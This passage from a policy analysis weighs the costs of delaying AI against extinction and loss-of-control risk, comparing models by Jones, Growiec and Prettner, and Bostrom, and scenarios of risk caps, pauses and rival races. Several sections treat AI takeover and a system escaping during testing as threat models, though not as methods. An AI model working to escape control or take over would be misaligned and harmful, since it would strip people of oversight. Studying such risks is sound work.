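| Output and 30,000 deaths | 0.020 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Output and 300,000 deaths | 0.10 | 1% | 10% |
| Output and 3 million deaths | 0.89 | 9% | 89% |

The number of deaths in the last row is close to the number of Americans who die each year from all causes. In the lower rows, the value of a statistical life hardly matters, because it applies both to the deaths a delay causes and to the deaths it prevents. A delay that causes 300,000 deaths in a population of 340 million has to lower everyone's risk of death by 0.088 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it causes.

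The risk of a catastrophe short of extinction can rarely justify such a delay. If the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the delay has to lower its probability by 25 percentage points to make up for the lost output alone. When the 300,000 deaths from the delay are included, the delay costs more than twice as much as the catastrophe, so it cannot break even.

The $500 billion figure also depends on the economy catching up after the year ends. If output stayed $500 billion lower in every later year, the loss would have a present value of $16.7 trillion at a 3% discount rate, and the required reduction would be 0.38 percentage points before counting any deaths. At a 7% rate, it would be 0.16 points. But society gives up the gains from AI only if AI would have gone well, so by the formula for forgone benefits, a baseline risk of 10% lowers every required reduction in the table by about a tenth.

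A cheap rule can easily become an expensive one if it delays AI. If a year of delay costs $500 billion in lost output, each day costs about $1.4 billion. An audit mandate that delayed AI by one day would therefore cost as much in lost output as almost 14 years of audit fees.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Some researchers have calculated the highest extinction risk worth accepting in exchange for advanced AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares a world without advanced AI, where consumption per person grows by 2% a year, with one where growth rises to 10% but AI may kill everyone as soon as society adopts it. The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last if the curvature is 1, but only half as much if it is 2.

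For a curvature of 2, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Being alive now is worth 6, which makes a year of life worth about six times a year's consumption. That fits the US estimates he uses, about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for consumption. He reduces future welfare by 2% a year, half for impatience and half because people die. A constant 7 then has a present value of 350. Without AI, the 1/c part takes off 25, leaving 325. With AI it takes off only 8.3, leaving 341.7. The two options break even when the probability of extinction is:

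1 − 325 / 341.7 = 4.9%

Even infinite consumption would raise the total to only 350 and the cut-off to only 7.1%. The cut-off at 10% growth is 35% if curvature is just above 1, where the value of getting richer has a much higher ceiling, and 1.9% if curvature is 3.

The cut-offs rise sharply if AI also extends life. Suppose it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100. At a curvature of 2, the total with AI becomes 458 and the cut-off rises to 29%. The cut-off is 57% at a curvature near 1 and 26.5% at a curvature of 3. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so medical progress can compensate for a risk of death much better than wealth can.

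Jones also has a simpler model in which society can run the AI for as long as it likes and faces the same risk of extinction each year. Running it for another year is worthwhile if the yearly risk is below the growth rate divided by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At 10% growth and a value of six, this break-even risk is 1.7% a year. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so the break-even risk falls.

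If the actual risk is 1% a year, society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With a curvature of 1, this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, it takes 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4%. If the actual risk is 2% a year, society should not start using AI at all, under any curvature Jones considers. Jones describes the 1% and 2% as made up, so the example shows only how much the decision depends on the assumed risk.

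Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cut-off, depending on whether AI extends life. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, Jones lowers the rate of impatience from 1% to −0.45%, which gives later generations much more weight. The cut-off then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not extend life, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does, because all those generations would live longer. In this example, concern for future generations favors caution only if AI would not greatly extend life.

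Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. As he acknowledges, many people consider the extinction risk worse, and counting it as worse would lower all the cut-offs.

### Why Growiec and Prettner tolerate much less risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) applies a similar method to an AI that takes over society's main decisions. In the paper's preferred case, the AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and the curvature of utility is 1.5. A planner acting for humanity should then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28% (misprinted as 0.0028% in one passage). The limit rises to 45% if curvature is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if it is 2.

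At a curvature of 2, Jones's model gives 4.9%, thousands of times Growiec and Prettner's figure, mainly because the two models value life differently. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption is at a subsistence minimum, and their results fit their formulas if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or $17 million for someone who consumes $40,000. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption.

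The last column of the table keeps their other assumptions but values a year of life at six times consumption.

| Curvature | Tolerable risk in their paper | With Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Their conclusion that a planner should avoid this kind of AI unless it is almost completely safe therefore depends on valuing life far above the usual estimates. With the usual value, the planner would still reject many of the risks that AI experts describe, but would accept a risk of a few percent.

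The analysis also covers extinction that comes later. In the preferred case, an AI that is certain to destroy humanity is still worth having if it does so at least 196 years after taking over, because discounting makes the later loss small. If the danger keeps growing with consumption and nobody limits it, the planner should never accept the AI.

These limits apply only if AI takes over, so they can be compared directly only with expert forecasts that also assume a takeover. In one of the paper's illustrations, there is a 50% chance that such an AI arrives, a 50% chance that it then takes over, a 50% chance that its goals are wrong from the start and, if they are right, a 50% chance that they go wrong later. The overall probability of catastrophe is 19%, but the probability given a takeover is 75%. Comparing the 19% with the limit would make a takeover look much safer than it is.

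Growiec and Prettner next ask how much people would pay to remove the risk. With a curvature of 1, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, society would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The share is so high because an economy that grows by 30% a year makes up for an eightfold cut in consumption in about seven years. The estimate measures what people would give up out of enormous future wealth, so it is a poor guide to what a government could collect today. It also assumes that the whole risk is removed.

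### Bostrom and the people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises average life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below:

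1 − 40 / 1,400 = 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If life afterward were also twice as good, it would be 67%. In the long-life case, the 97% limit falls to 44% with a 3% annual discount rate and a constant death rate, because discounting gives most of the extra centuries almost no weight.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk. His next model allows society to wait while safety research lowers the danger. But about 170,000 people die every day, and some of them could have lived to benefit from AI if it had launched sooner. For most of the inputs he tests, the best delay is at most a few years. The longest delays are best when safety progress is fairly slow but still useful, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress lowers the risk too little to justify one.

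The best delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate. A constant rate that gives people an average of 40 more years to live is 2.5% a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most people are still far from old age. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and halves every five years, the best time to launch is after about two years at a death rate of 2.5%, and after about ten years at 0.76%. The second delay would be somewhat shorter if the calculation included the rise in death rates as people alive today age. Bostrom's constant rate therefore overstates how many people would die during a short wait.

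In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that the position supported by Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says in the online version of his paper that other important factors affect which timeline is best overall. The paper's largest omission is future generations. It is best read as an estimate of what people alive today would lose from delay, which advocates of a pause often leave out.

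### Tolerable risk and the case for delay

The risk limits in these papers range from almost zero to 97%, but they are not enough to determine whether a delay is worthwhile. A planner who would accept a 35% risk rather than never have AI should still wait a year if that would lower the risk to 20%.

The table shows how much a one-year delay must lower a 5% risk of extinction to break even under each model's assumptions, if growth and death rates stay at their old levels during the year. It also shows how long one company could run at the AI Futures Project's risk cap of 1% a month before the total risk reached each limit.

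| Assumptions | Highest tolerable risk | Time to reach it at 1% a month | Required reduction for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, curvature 1.5 | 0.28% | 8 days | None |
| Jones, curvature 2 | 4.9% | 5 months | 0.1 points |
| Jones, curvature 2, death rate halved | 29% | 2.8 years | 0.6 points |
| Bostrom, 20 extra years of life | 33% | 3.4 years | 0.7 points |
| Jones, curvature near 1 | 35% | 3.6 years | 0.6 points |
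| Growiec and Prettner, curvature 1 | 45% | 5 years | 1.2 points |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life | 97% | 29 years | 2.3 points |

The models' results differ much less on a delay than on whether to have AI at all. If a year of extra safety work would lower a 5% risk to 2%, the delay is worthwhile under every set of assumptions in the table. If it would lower the risk only to 4.8%, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on AI's effects on health and growth. In the first row, the delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the risk, because 5% is far above what that planner would accept.

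A cap of 1% a month is not especially cautious, as the third column shows. Over a year, it allows an 11% chance of catastrophe from one company, and about 30% from three companies if their risks are independent. Under Jones's assumptions with a curvature of 2, one company at the cap would use up the tolerable risk in five months.

### How much safety a delay buys

A delay lowers the risk only if people use the time well. In the example with a $4.4 trillion cost, if the baseline risk is 10%, a one-year delay breaks even if safety work would halve the risk every 69 years or faster. At a baseline risk of 1%, it would have to halve the risk every 6.6 years, and at the superforecasters' 0.38%, every 2.3 years.

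Gan examines this question for the 2026 proposals. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Any delay can last at most 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

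The last and most dangerous system would carry about 57 times the risk that the monthly cap allows, so safety research has to halve its risk almost six times. At the assumed rate, each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, so it can meet both the cap and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

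One way to do this is to work only on safety at first and then follow the original development path. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This plan reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8% at the lowest research productivity for which it meets both limits. Customers would get no AI services for the first two years and would lose 13% of the services' value over five years.

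If those services would be worth $5 trillion to Americans over the five years, the lost 13% is worth $650 billion. Giving that up breaks even if it reduces the risk of losing control by 0.015 percentage points, assuming that losing control would kill everyone. The scenario's reduction is 67 points. That margin leaves room for serious errors, but the 75% and the productivity of safety research are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. If safety research achieved nothing, Americans would lose the services without any reduction in risk.

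Delay can increase the risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of building a stronger system from the danger of running the systems that already exist. A pause stops only the first, and only while it lasts. If existing systems carried a risk of 0.05% a month, a one-year pause would add about 0.6 percentage points of risk, and it would have to lower later risk by more than that to reduce the total.

The choice between a pause and a risk cap also determines what the analyst solves for. A pause has a set length, so the analyst solves for the risk reduction needed to justify it. Because a cap sets the level of risk instead, the analyst solves for the longest delay worth accepting. If each year of delay is as bad as a 0.1-percentage-point risk of extinction, a cap that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to ten years. A government that adopts a cap should say how long a delay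 it would accept, because nobody knows in advance how long companies will need to comply.

### If rivals continue

Opponents of a US pause argue that another country would build the same systems anyway, perhaps less carefully. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that some people treat the danger of misaligned AI as a reason to race. An analyst can include the rival's risk in the calculation. Suppose a US delay lowers the risk from American systems from 5% to 4%, but creates a chance that a rival whose systems carry a 12% risk will finish first. If that chance is 10%, the overall risk is 4.8%, and the reduction of 0.2 points still exceeds a break-even threshold of 0.1 points. The delay no longer breaks even if the chance exceeds about 11%, and at 15% it raises the overall risk to 5.2%.

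The objection is therefore persuasive against a long pause that one country adopts alone, but weaker against a short one. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is ahead by four to eight months of progress. A pause of a few months might preserve some of that lead, but a second year of pausing would probably help only if the rival stopped too.

Companies and countries may race even when everyone would be better off waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors who would all suffer the same ruin, whoever deployed the dangerous system. Each competitor would lose the same amount from ruin whether it led or followed, so that loss cancels out when it decides whether to go first. A planner acting for all of them would count the loss and wait for a larger expected gain. A delay can therefore fail a break-even test for a single competitor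 but easily pass one for the group.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a self-interested country that is likely to win the race may still choose to pause if it considers catastrophe sufficiently probable and severe. When both countries fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, they race. An agreement that lets each verify that the other has stopped would reduce the fear of being overtaken, which is why IFP recommends investing in verification technology before anyone decides on a pause.

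Rules can also push companies to move abroad. If 30% of the risk that the audit mandate would have averted moved to countries without audits, the audits would have to avert one $1 billion event at home every seven years, instead of every ten, to break even. But a modest audit fee gives companies little reason to move, and a law can cover every system sold in the country wherever its developer is based. A long ban on development gives companies a much stronger reason to leave. IFP's criteria for near-term policies therefore include low costs if the danger proves small and no systematic disadvantage for cautious companies and countries.

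### Waiting for information

A delay may be worthwhile even if it does not make AI safer, because people may learn how dangerous AI is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, and a year of testing would reveal which. The average is 5.05%, slightly above Jones's cut-off of 4.9% for a curvature of 2, so a planner who had to decide now would reject AI forever. After waiting, the planner could adopt AI if the risk turned out to be 0.1% and reject it otherwise. Waiting therefore raises expected welfare by about 2.4%.

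Waiting for this information has no value to a planner who would accept AI even at a 10% risk. A complete halt might also stop the tests that produce the information. Bostrom finds that for many inputs the best plan is to move quickly until a highly capable system exists, then pause briefly before full deployment, while researchers can study the system itself. That plan is attractive if the system is safe to study, but it doesn't account for the danger that it escapes during testing.

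Jones suggests that it may be best to delay AI until its risk cannot fall any further, and only then compare the remaining risk with the cut-off. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses to Jones's model. Its original code returned local optima, and a 2025 correction showed that in some cases the optimal pause was longer than zero. Such models can help identify which assumptions favor waiting, but a government should not choose the length of a pause based on any one of them.

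Delay and haste can both cause permanent harm. A government can end a pause, but it can't bring back the people whom earlier AI would have saved. It also can't reverse an extinction caused by moving too fast. IFP proposes starting now to build the ability to slow AI and deciding later whether to use it, with thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research. Companies that crossed a threshold would move staff and computing power to safety work or to new uses of existing AI, so society would lose less than in a general pause.

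Preparing in this way costs very little compared with a delay. IFP's proposed budget for the federal testing center totals $420 million over five years. Suppose a well-timed slowdown of AI would be worth $4.4 trillion more than it cost. The center would then break even if it raised the chance of such a slowdown by about 1 in 10,000.
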